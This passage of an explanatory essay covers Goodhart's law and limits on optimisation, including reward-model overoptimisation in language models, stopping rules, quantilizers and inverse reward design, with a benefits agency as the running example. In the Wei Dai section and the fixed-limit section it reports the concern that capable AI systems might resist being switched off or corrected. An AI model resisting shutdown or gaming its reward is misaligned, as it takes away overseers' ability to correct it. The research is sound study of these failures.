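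In the agency's case, the software could copy the officers in 99 checks out of 100 and use the other check on a file with an absurdly high score. The average score would rise sharply, the penalty would be tiny, and the checks would be no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because optimisation achieves nothing, although the result may be no worse than the reference policy. They proved that such policies exist but did not show that training will find them.

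If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty provably raises the average value of the goal without limit. This result depends on independence, which the proof that the penalty can fail does not assume.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores that looked approximately normally distributed for 16,000 texts generated by a language model. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random words and symbols were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring input they found 1 per cent of the time would drift by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in reward, so the search found no way to get a huge score with little drift. However, they could search only a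 minute part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

The obvious objection to these results is that the discrepancy is rarely independent of the goal. For example, the agency may have precise records for large overpayments and poor ones for ordinary files. This seems harmless because the errors fall on files that matter less.

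Suppose the goal is standard normal, as before, and files within one unit of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all other files have no error. The top 37 per cent of files by score then average about 0.74 on the goal, but the top 1 per cent average only about 0.34. If every file had errors with a standard deviation of 2, the top 1 per cent would average 1.19. Removing the errors from the best files makes hard selection much worse because those files no longer benefit from errors that raise their scores, and very few are valuable enough to outscore the ordinary files that do.

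Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, respond to the objection by dropping the assumption of independence in two cases. In the first, goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. As the threshold m rises, the average goal of the selected cases approaches

m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half the threshold, as calculated earlier. Whenever the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the fraction is positive and the average goal grows without limit as the threshold rises, even though the goal's correlation with the proxy among the selected cases goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. If a + c is negative, selection lowers the average goal, but nobody would choose such a proxy because it is negatively correlated with the goal across all cases.

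In their second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution and the discrepancy has a power-law tail, with large discrepancies most likely where the goal is low. Tightening the selection then drives the average goal down to zero, its minimum. A lighter tail makes this happen faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a more extreme example, in which the average goal falls without limit. The discrepancy there has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is slightly thicker where the goal is worse.

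Dependence can change the nature of the effect even when both tails are light. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that it does not, but they proved this only for jointly normal variables. In the example with precise records for the best files, both tails are light, yet selecting harder reduces the average goal. The agency therefore needs to know both the overall tail of the discrepancy and whether worthless files have larger errors than valuable ones.

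### Overoptimisation in language models

Researchers have tested these predictions most thoroughly with best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. A larger n means more optimisation pressure. The corresponding drift is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

To measure the decline, researchers need a stand-in for the true goal. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the main result, which is that as the KL divergence K grows, the gold reward at first rises roughly like √K, then falls. OpenAI had earlier written of its own experiments that, in tasks such as summarisation,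 reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n sampling would need n ≈ 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

The agency's selection of the top 1 per cent amounts to 4.6 nats, but the agency should not assume that this is safe because it is under 10. The 10-nat figure describes particular reward models and tasks, and a faulty data match can ruin a selection at any number of nats. OpenAI also warns that nats from different methods are not equivalent.

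Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clear law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two answers. They then used each proxy to choose one of n answers to each of 128 new questions, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

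Their theory, which assumes normally distributed rewards, limits the possible gain to

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers relevant to a typical question. Optimisation pressure should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Any less wastes information, and any more risks overoptimising.

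For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, a curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and a curve proportional to M explained only 57.1 per cent. The exact form is therefore uncertain for that proxy, but it is much clearer that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent. The agency also can't get a number from the formula, because nobody has measured p for benefit files, and the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement.

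Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, avoided that weakness by using tasks such as mathematics and programming, where one can check whether an answer is right. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both sets of scores are normal, with means μ_c for correct answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The turning point is roughly

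n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This decline can occur without heavy-tailed errors. It happens because the size of the errors depends on whether the answer is correct, which is why the independence assumption matters so much. The researchers scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, using reward models ranked near the top of a public list. In most settings, correct answers had a higher average score, and wrong answers' scores often varied more.

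In this formula, the turning point n* is also very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, n* is about 23 when the standard deviations differ by 0.4 and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. An agency that estimated the spread of its errors from a few dozen checks could easily confuse these two cases.

Even so, Yano and colleagues built a stopping rule that works without knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, it fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the higher-scoring group as correct. If scores in the lower group vary more, it estimates n* and stops there. The main test used a reward model for which accuracy declined particularly often. The rule beat ordinary best-of-n with fewer samples where accuracy declined, but did not improve accuracy where it kept rising. It relies on correct answers forming a separate,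 higher-scoring group, which a benefits agency could not assume.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey later work and report the same decline outside best-of-n, in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. It sometimes begins before the first pass through the training data is complete. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. Many of the accuracy curves measured by Yano and colleagues kept rising, so Wang, Tian and colleagues go too far in calling overoptimisation a structural guarantee whenever the objective is a compressed version of what people want.

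### Early stopping in reinforcement learning

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues estimated how common the decline is outside language models. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions bring the most reward. The researchers generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure on the proxy increased. These worlds are far simpler than real applications, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often the decline would occur in deployed systems.

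Geometry can explain why the true reward declines as a policy is optimised for a proxy. Each policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, with coordinates that record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction increases both rewards at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it to keep increasing the proxy, which may reduce the true reward.

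Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. If the controller knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training can safely continue while the proxy's rate of increase per unit of change in behaviour is at least sin θ times the greatest possible rate. For θ = 30°, training should stop when this rate falls below half the maximum. Until then, the direction of change is within 60° of the proxy's, which is itself within 30° of any true reward the controller considers possible. The change is therefore within 90° of all those rewards, so none of them can fall.

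The rule prevented every decline in the experiments. But it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward would start to fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. This is a large loss when only about a fifth of runs decline at all. It may be worth accepting if a decline would mean serious harm, but hardly if it would mean a modest loss of efficiency.

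The guarantee also depends on θ. The researchers knew the true reward, so they could calculate θ exactly. If a controller sets θ too low, the true reward can decline as much as it would without the rule. If they set it too high, they stop optimising too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, so the rule is only as reliable as those judgements.

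### The case for a fixed limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation set in advance, because nobody can predict where the breaking point is. Some steps in the argument are better supported than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Training does not produce a model that fully satisfies its objective | The division into three non-negative errors is a mathematical identity; that they exceed zero in practice is a well-supported observation |
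| The objective differs from what the developer wants | An assumption with strong support from real systems |
| The tail of the discrepancy determines whether hard optimisation does harm | Theorems for particular distributions, mostly with independence |
| The discrepancy probably doesn't have a thinner tail than the goal | An assumption |
| Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance | An inference from the difficulty of writing the goal down |

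The three errors in the first row come from a model too limited to represent the best solution, from finite data and from imperfect training. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the tail theorems cover specific families of distributions and describe the harmful regime only as a plausible default. They defend the fourth step by arguing that the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves unconstrained. This argument is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish how thick the tail is. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, which is evidence against a thick tail but doesn't resolve the question of dependence.

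The inference in the last row is the weakest part of the argument. People can often measure a goal in individual cases without being able to write a formula for it. For example, an officer can establish what a check was worth, and a mathematician can tell whether an answer is right. The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues estimates a turning point from scores alone, though only for a suitable kind of problem. The general claim that nobody can locate the breaking point is therefore false, but a more limited version is convincing because samples contain few extreme cases, the turning point can be very sensitive to small errors, and a more capable system may reach outcomes that appear in no sample.

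As a remedy, Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. But without knowing where the breaking point is, nobody can be sure that a particular limit lies below it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that a sufficiently capable system causes catastrophe unless its proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. This proof and the paper's result on constrained systems support having some limit, but they don't show where to set it.

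A fixed limit is still sensible when a single failure could be irreversible, because the controller cannot learn from going too far. Maier and colleagues have this situation in mind, since they expect highly capable systems to resist correction. The benefits agency, by contrast, can check a few files, pay compensation for mistakes and change the threshold next year, so it should set its limit by measurement.

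### Choosing a fraction and a stopping point

The agency can start by comparing the results of its checks by rank. In the example with merged records, the files ranked 1 to 20 average 0 on the goal and those ranked 21 to 100 average about 1.94, a difference large enough to show up in one year's checks. If the highest-scoring files are worth less than those just below them, narrowing the selection further will do harm. If they are worth more, the agency can narrow the selection, at least until scores go beyond the range it has checked.

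Detecting smaller differences takes more data. If the value of a check has a standard deviation of 1 within each band of ranks, the agency needs about 90 checks per band to detect a difference of 0.3. It could combine several years of checks if the model and benefit rules have stayed much the same.

The data have to come from the tail, because a random sample of 100 files would miss all 20 merged records about four times in five. Random checks can fill gaps in the labels, but they provide little information about the extremes. OpenAI describes an efficient way to reuse labelled cases. Once researchers have measured the goal for one large sample of answers, they can estimate the average result for every smaller n from all the subsets of that size. The agency could similarly use one set of checked files to compare many thresholds, as long as it allows for how it chose those files.

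For each checked file, the agency should also record the discrepancy between the score and the value its managers place on the result. It can then calculate how far discrepancies above a chosen threshold exceed it on average. As the threshold rises, this average excess shrinks for a normal distribution, stays constant for an exponential one and grows in proportion to the threshold for a power law. If the average excess is €700 at a threshold of €2,000 and €1,400 at €4,000, the tail is probably thick and the agency should avoid the most extreme scores. It should repeat the calculation separately for files that proved valuable and files that proved worthless, because the combined results can hide a dangerous dependence between a file's discrepancy and its value.

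The easiest precaution is to treat implausibly high scores as possible data errors. If a clerk verifies the identity match for every file that scores higher than any file in past checks, the 20 merged records drop out and the top 100 of the remaining files again average about 1.88. Where the agency can't verify extreme scores, it can draw its 100 checks at random from the top 300, which limits the damage from any small group of bad files. Quantilizers similarly choose at random from the top fraction of a base distribution.

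To decide when to stop training, the agency should set aside from the training data some files for which it has measured the goal. It can save the model at regular intervals, rank these files with each version and compare the measured value of the top-ranked files. If that value falls while the proxy keeps improving, the agency should go back to an earlier version. It should then confirm the choice on files it has not yet used, because the version that does best on a small sample is likely to look better than it is, which is another case of the optimizer's curse.

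## Choosing actions when the worst cases are unknown

The agency could find its 20 merged records because officers had checked files near the top of the list and recorded what each check was worth. Rarer failures don't show up in such records. Suppose about 1 in 10,000 of the checks officers choose for themselves leads to an eviction because it stops a payment, and nobody knows which entries in a file predict this. At 100 checks a year, officers would cause about one eviction a century. The managers know the score is roughly right for the files officers usually pick, but they can't list the files for which it is badly wrong.

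### Why averaging over known errors does not help

The managers might write several objectives, give each a probability and rank files by the average. Suppose checking an unfamiliar kind of file is worth €4,000, €3,000 and −€1,000 under three equally probable objectives. The average is €2,000, so the software treats this file like one that is worth €2,000 to check under all three. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that maximising expected reward over several possible objectives is equivalent to maximising their mean. The average is therefore another fixed proxy, and it discards the disagreement between objectives that the managers could have used as a warning.

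Averaging corrects for errors whose size the agency knows, which is why shrinking noisy scores works. But if none of the three objectives counts evictions, their average doesn't either. According to *AISC team report*, designers also usually have little data on the true value of the best-scoring actions, so a system must rely on prior assumptions about how far to trust the proxy.

Including the right objective among the candidates may not be enough. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski argues that an objective's probability sets only the rate at which the optimiser trades it against the others. Suppose the true objective has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.6, with scores on each ranging from 0 to 1. An action that scores 1 on the true objective and 0 on the wrong one averages 0.4, while an action with the opposite scores averages 0.6. The optimiser chooses the second action,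 which scores 0 on the true objective. Only a probability above one half rules this out in general. Demski grants that real candidates overlap, because people consider them plausible for similar reasons, and that this makes a total sacrifice of the true objective less likely.

### How a nearly correct proxy can choose the worst outcome

A more accurate proxy removes the danger only if it is nearly perfect. Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train a system until its value function g closely matches their own, f, and then let it optimise the world. An optimiser starts from some distribution over states of the world. As its power grows, the expected value of g rises, and in the limit all the probability concentrates on states where g is near its maximum. Cross and colleagues call g η-catastrophic if the expected value of f ends up at or below η for every starting distribution and every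 optimiser. When η is the lowest value f can take, they call g catastrophic. The definition is demanding because it excludes proxies that do terrible harm under most optimisers but not all.

The simplest model has finitely many states. People assign each state a value f between 0 and 1, the proxy assigns it a value g in the same range, and training limits the share of states on which f and g disagree. If people value no state at 1, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the limit allows at least one disagreement. The proof constructs g by copying f and changing the value of the worst state to 1.

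Their example is a railway junction where a system controls two switches as two trains approach.

| Switches | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One common optimiser multiplies each state's probability by e^(kg), where k is the optimiser's power, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If all four states start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent and the average value to people is 0.50. At k = 10, the chance of a crash is 70 per cent and the average value is 0.26. At k = 50, the chance of a crash is 99 per cent and the average value is 0.01.

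This proxy is wrong about one state in four, but in a larger system a much smaller share of errors can be catastrophic. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and a system that agrees with people about 99.9 per cent of them can still rank the worst one first. More disagreement can be allowed safely if people consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst one. If f takes at least three different values and m of the N states are perfect, such a proxy exists only when the permitted share of disagreements is at least (m + 1)/N. With 99 perfect states out of 1,000, this minimum is 10 per cent.

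In the continuous model, training ensures that f and g rarely differ by more than some tolerance on states drawn from a sampling distribution. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can meet this condition, however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. They construct one by adding a spike to f at its worst state, so thin that random samples almost always miss it. A strong optimiser then picks that state.

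Their last model covers proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. If the feasible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when people value some state on the frontier at η or less. The frontier consists of the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Suppose people value 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and a and b are nonnegative and total at most 10. The proxy is highest at a = 0 and b = 10, which people value at 10, although they could have had 20. That loss is large, but the state is still far better than the worst feasible one, which is worth 0. Cross and colleagues find that a fully catastrophic proxy of this kind requires an unusually shaped feasible set.

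All these theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spiked proxy unnatural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk requires a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. The obvious choice is a distribution that favours simple functions, but it can make the risk arbitrarily large or small, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

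The railway example adds no evidence about real systems either. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) takes no side on whether almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction, but it sets out conditions that a model must meet to inform that debate. One condition is that the things people care about must not be basic labels in the model. The railway example fails this condition because "crash" is a basic label. The theorems do show that a low error rate on sampled cases cannot by itself make unlimited optimisation safe. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should consider systems that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers.

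### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of acceptable actions, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

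The agency could approximate this by asking officers to nominate 1,000 files, choosing them as they would choose their own checks, and letting the software pick the 100 with the highest scores. Checks that officers choose themselves lead to an eviction once in 10,000 checks, so checking all 1,000 nominated files would cause 0.1 evictions on average. The software can pick only from those files, so its 100 checks cause at most 0.1 evictions on average, however wrong the score is. With q = 0.1, the eviction rate is therefore at most one in 1,000 checks.

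The general proof is just as short. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer picks each action in the top fraction with probability γ(a)/q and all others with probability zero, apart from a small adjustment for actions at the boundary. So P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, and therefore

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

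The expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds for every possible cost function c, so the controller can be used without knowing which actions are costly.

Other rules meet the same bound. For example, if the agency drew ten actions from the base distribution and took the highest-scoring one, no action would be more than ten times as likely as it was under that distribution. Taylor proved that the quantilizer gives the best guarantee when an adversary chooses the true objective, as long as the hidden harm averages at most k under the base distribution.

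To see why, take any rule and let t be the largest value of P(a)/γ(a). The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole hidden cost on the action with that ratio. That action's cost can be as high as k/γ(a), so the rule loses P(a) × k/γ(a) = tk on average, and its guaranteed value is its average proxy value minus tk. For a given t, the rule with the highest average proxy value gives each action a probability of tγ(a), starting with the top-ranked action, until the probabilities sum to 1. This rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. A rule that sometimes takes an action outside the base has no guarantee, since the adversary can make that action arbitrarily costly.

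Suppose the files that officers would choose have normally distributed predicted values, with a mean of €600 and a standard deviation of €400. If the managers price an eviction at €200,000, the hidden cost averages €20 per check when officers choose the files.

| q | Average predicted value | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €600 | €20 | €580 |
| 0.5 | €919 | €40 | €879 |
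| 0.1 | €1,302 | €200 | €1,102 |
| 0.05 | €1,425 | €400 | €1,025 |
| 0.01 | €1,666 | €2,000 | −€334 |

The guarantee is highest near q = 0.1. The actual result may be much better, because the hidden cost reaches its limit only if every dangerous file is in the top fraction.

### Choosing q, repeating choices and trusting the base

The best q depends on k, which the agency doesn't know. If officers' choices caused an eviction once in 1,000 checks, k would be €200 and the best q would be a little over one half. An agency that kept q at 0.1 would then have a guaranteed value of −€698. Such rare failures are hard to estimate through testing, and a few years of checks can't provide a reliable estimate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned but also increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Reinforcement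 Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold as given and leaves open when a system could adjust it from experience.

The risk also accumulates. Over 1,000 checks, or ten years, officers' own choices have about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one eviction. With a quantilizer at q = 0.1, the chance could be up to 63 per cent. The bound weakens much faster if the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose officers pick a file from a certain street in 1 check out of 100. A quantilizer that makes each choice separately could pick from that street in 1 check out of 10. The chance of three checks in a row falling there would then rise from one in a million to one in 1,000, a factor of 1,000 compared with 10 for a single check.

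The agency could restore the factor of 10 by having the quantilizer choose among whole lists of 100 files. But lists differ much less than files do, and their average predicted values have a standard deviation of only €40. The agency would therefore lose almost all the benefit of the ranking, because the top tenth of lists would average €670 per check, compared with €1,302 when the software ranks individual files.

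The guarantee also depends on how much harm the base does. If officers harmed one household in 50, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could harm up to one in five. The staff of the Dutch tax authority, who had instructions to treat nationality as a sign of fraud, would have been a poor base at any q. Using all 10,000 files as the base wouldn't solve this. Drawing 100 checks at random from the software's top 300 would then be a quantilizer with q = 0.03, but it is guaranteed only to do at most 33 times as much harm as checking files at random.

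The proof also assumes that the proxy never leaves out benefits. Suppose half of officers' checks do €500 of good that the score ignores, by correcting underpayments, and the other half do €500 of hidden harm. The average hidden cost is zero, so the guaranteed limit on the quantilizer's hidden cost, 1/q times that average, is also zero. But if the harmful checks have the higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only those and loses €500 each time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to cases where hidden benefits have a known upper limit. Without any limit on hidden benefits or harms, only imitating the base has a guarantee.

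Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations as the base. In one, a robot had to hop forwards, but its proxy rewarded leaning forwards, and a system trained to maximise the proxy fell over. In another, a pinball player could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than maximisers in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only in the pinball task. These results are good evidence against maximising a bad proxy but weak evidence for using one to rank demonstrations. Any agency considering a quantilizer should compare it with leaving the choice to its officers.

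### Treating the written objective as evidence

Hidden harms are easier to avoid if the software can detect situations its designers never considered. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the objective a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If the true objective has weights w, the probability that the designer writes a given objective is proportional to exp(b w·φ), where φ is the average outcome of the behaviour that the written objective produces in training and b is larger for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w.

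In their experiments, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. Its designer thinks only of dirt and grass, and the training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map is 5 per cent lava. Because the training map had no lava, the robot would have behaved the same there whether lava carried a large penalty, no penalty or a reward. The designer's objective is therefore no evidence for one of these over another. The robot samples a set of candidate objectives and picks the route with the best worst-case score across them. This route avoids the lava, while a robot that follows the written objective literally may drive through it.

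The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It worked less well when the objective relied on a classifier trained on the known kinds of terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before the robot compared possible actions.

For the benefits agency, the lowest value that any of the three candidate objectives gives the unfamiliar file is −€1,000. A file that all three value at €700 or more would therefore rank above it, although the unfamiliar file has the higher average. But the comparison depends on a reference point. If the agency sets the value of leaving a file alone at zero, the software will leave alone every file that any candidate objective values below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot did best when it compared outcomes with the average outcome in training.

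They acknowledge that worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so their robot would also go round a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. The method can't work well unless the candidate objectives include a reasonable approximation of the true one, and its simple model of error doesn't allow for designers who repeatedly make the same kind of mistake.

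Planning for the worst case and averaging are two ends of a range. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a pessimistic value for language models trained with uncertain reward models. The value is −β ln E[e^(−r/β)], where r is the uncertain reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. It approaches the average reward as β grows and the minimum as β nears zero. For the unfamiliar file, it is €1,758 at β = €10,000, €74 at β = €1,000 and −€890 at β = €100. The formula makes the degree of pessimism explicit, but it relies on the managers' three valuations to represent everything that could be wrong.

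In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy, rather than listing candidates. They train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. In five simulated environments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalised departures from the reference policy.

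Their bound also shows how much this protection limits selection. Suppose the agency takes officers' choices as the reference, scores are normally distributed and the correlation between score and true value is 0.9. Selecting the top tenth then guarantees a gain of 0.52 standard deviations of true value, but selecting the top 1 per cent could bring a loss of 1.78. At a correlation of 0.71, even selecting the top tenth could bring a loss of 0.47, although it gained 1.24 on average in the earlier example with independent normal errors. The correlation also doesn't cover cases the reference policy never reaches, where the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad.

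### Objects of unknown value

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) proposes that systems allow for values people forgot to mention. In his example, a robot loses 1 point for each turn it takes to reach a flag, and runs over a baby on the way. If its programmers add a penalty of 100 points for running over babies, it takes a new route and smashes some vases. Armstrong suggests telling the robot that the baby is one example of the things it shouldn't crush.

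The robot then meets six types of object whose value it doesn't know. From other examples, it has learned that people typically value about one in six types of object, and value those a tenth as much as a baby. Its best route takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6 ≈ −12.33.

The estimate of one in six may be too low, because people are better at seeing what they value after losing it. Suppose people start with an estimate of one in twelve, raise it to one in nine after the robot has crushed too many things, and settle on one in six, but in hindsight they value one in three of the objects. The robot can learn from this pattern and raise its estimate straight to one in three. Avoiding one more object then saves 3.33 points on average instead of 1.67, so a detour of three extra turns becomes worthwhile. Armstrong compares this to correcting for the planning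 fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, by looking at how long similar projects took. The agency could make a similar correction by comparing the harms its managers listed each year with those that later emerged from appeals.

Another of his proposals is to preserve the features that accompany success. A system might learn cancer surgery from examples, each scored by how many cancer cells remain. It could copy the surgeons' work with a scalpel, remove the growth more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid, which would leave no cancer cells. In the training examples, patients with good scores tended to survive, live for years afterwards, thank the surgeon and pay more tax. If the system tries to improve its score while keeping these features roughly as they were, it will choose the laser over the acid.

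However, some features that accompany success are bad. Patients who live longer are more likely to develop dementia, and a system that preserved every feature would ensure that they still developed it. It might also cause the usual amount of pain and pressure patients to thank it. People therefore have to tell the system which features it may change, and it should start with small changes so that they can object. This feedback makes the limit easier to calibrate than a quantilizer's q, but the limit would still allow a harm that changes none of the recorded features.

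### Wei Dai's objections

Armstrong concluded that if people account properly for all their uncertainty, no Goodhart problem remains. Commenting on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai asked how a system could discover uncertainty that its designers had left out completely, such as when they assign a value of exactly zero, with no uncertainty, to a kind of computation that is in fact terrible. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was "more aspirational", and that his main point was that people can defeat Goodhart's law in certain circumstances. Armstrong thereby conceded most of the objection. Under Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence can change a probability of exactly 1, and correcting for overconfidence works only for quantities that someone thought to estimate.

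Dai also asked whether the uncertainty would ever end. Armstrong said it would not, because some human concepts stay fuzzy even for someone who knows every fact. Dai objected that a powerful system might then spend vast resources forever on things people might value but don't. People would need to be able to switch it off, and the system might resist, or hinder their attempts to work out what they value, since their values would then diverge from its own. Dai argued that if people could reliably switch it off, their safety would come mostly from that ability.

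Armstrong answered that a known loss may be worth accepting to avoid a likely failure, especially if people value extra resources less as they gain more. This is reasonable for a choice between two systems, but it leaves open how people would keep control of the one they chose. The benefits agency can stop using its software on any working day, so Dai's second objection has little force there. The first objection applies fully, because the agency's managers could easily assign no value to something that matters.

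In a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong agreed that the true objective must be among the candidates, but disputed the claim that it needs a probability above one half. If the true objective falls steeply when something vital is lost, it influences the decision even when its probability is small. For example, if an objective with a probability of 0.1 assigns a loss of €200,000 to an eviction, it lowers the average value of any check that would cause one by €20,000. This is a good answer for harms whose severity people already know.

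Armstrong later defended averaging against worst-case rules in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. Suppose people know that exactly one of a trillion trillion variables is vital, but not which one. A worst-case rule treats all of them as vital. If one is already below its safe level, the rule will give up almost any amount of other value for a tiny chance of raising it. Armstrong argues that anyone with a good reason to prefer a worst-case rule can build that reason into the average. The argument fails when the controller knows only that hidden costs are rare under the base distribution, since a bound on the average cost doesn't determine how to distribute probability among possible harms. Armstrong also accepts that averaging fails if it leaves out a key variable.

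### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the controller must know | What it gives up | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over objectives | Candidates that include the true objective, with fair probabilities | Some efficiency if a candidate is wrong | Gains on wrong objectives outweigh a disaster on the true one |
| Inverse reward design with worst-case planning | The situations the designer considered, and suitable candidates | Unfamiliar opportunities | No candidate counts the harm |
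| Worst case over correlated objectives | The correlation under a reference policy | Most gains from hard selection | The correlation is lower than estimated |
| Quantilizer | A base distribution and its average hidden cost | Gains from the most extreme actions | The base is unsafe, or harm comes from combinations of choices |
| Armstrong's correction for overconfidence | How far past estimates of what people value fell short | Time spent avoiding harmless things | The harm is of a kind nobody estimated |
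| Preserving features of success | Scored examples, and which features may change | Improvements that alter other features | The harm leaves the features unchanged |

The benefits agency could readily use a quantilizer, because its officers already choose files and can nominate 1,000 of them. In keeping with inverse reward design, it can also send unfamiliar kinds of file to an officer without calculating probabilities.

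Making the base safer would help more than finding the best q. Suppose officers waited to hear from the claimant before suspending payments, and evictions fell from 1 in 10,000 checks to 1 in 100,000. The average hidden cost would fall from €20 to €2 per check. The best q would then be about 0.015, and the guaranteed value would rise from €1,102 to about €1,480 per check.

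## Allowing for people who change their behaviour to suit the score

A quantilizer's guarantee assumes that the files stay the same whatever rule the agency uses to rank them. Claimants who know or guess what raises their score may change what they report, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. An agency that expects this can choose a rule that allows for it, though such a rule often leaves honest claimants somewhat worse off.

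### A game between the controller and the applicants

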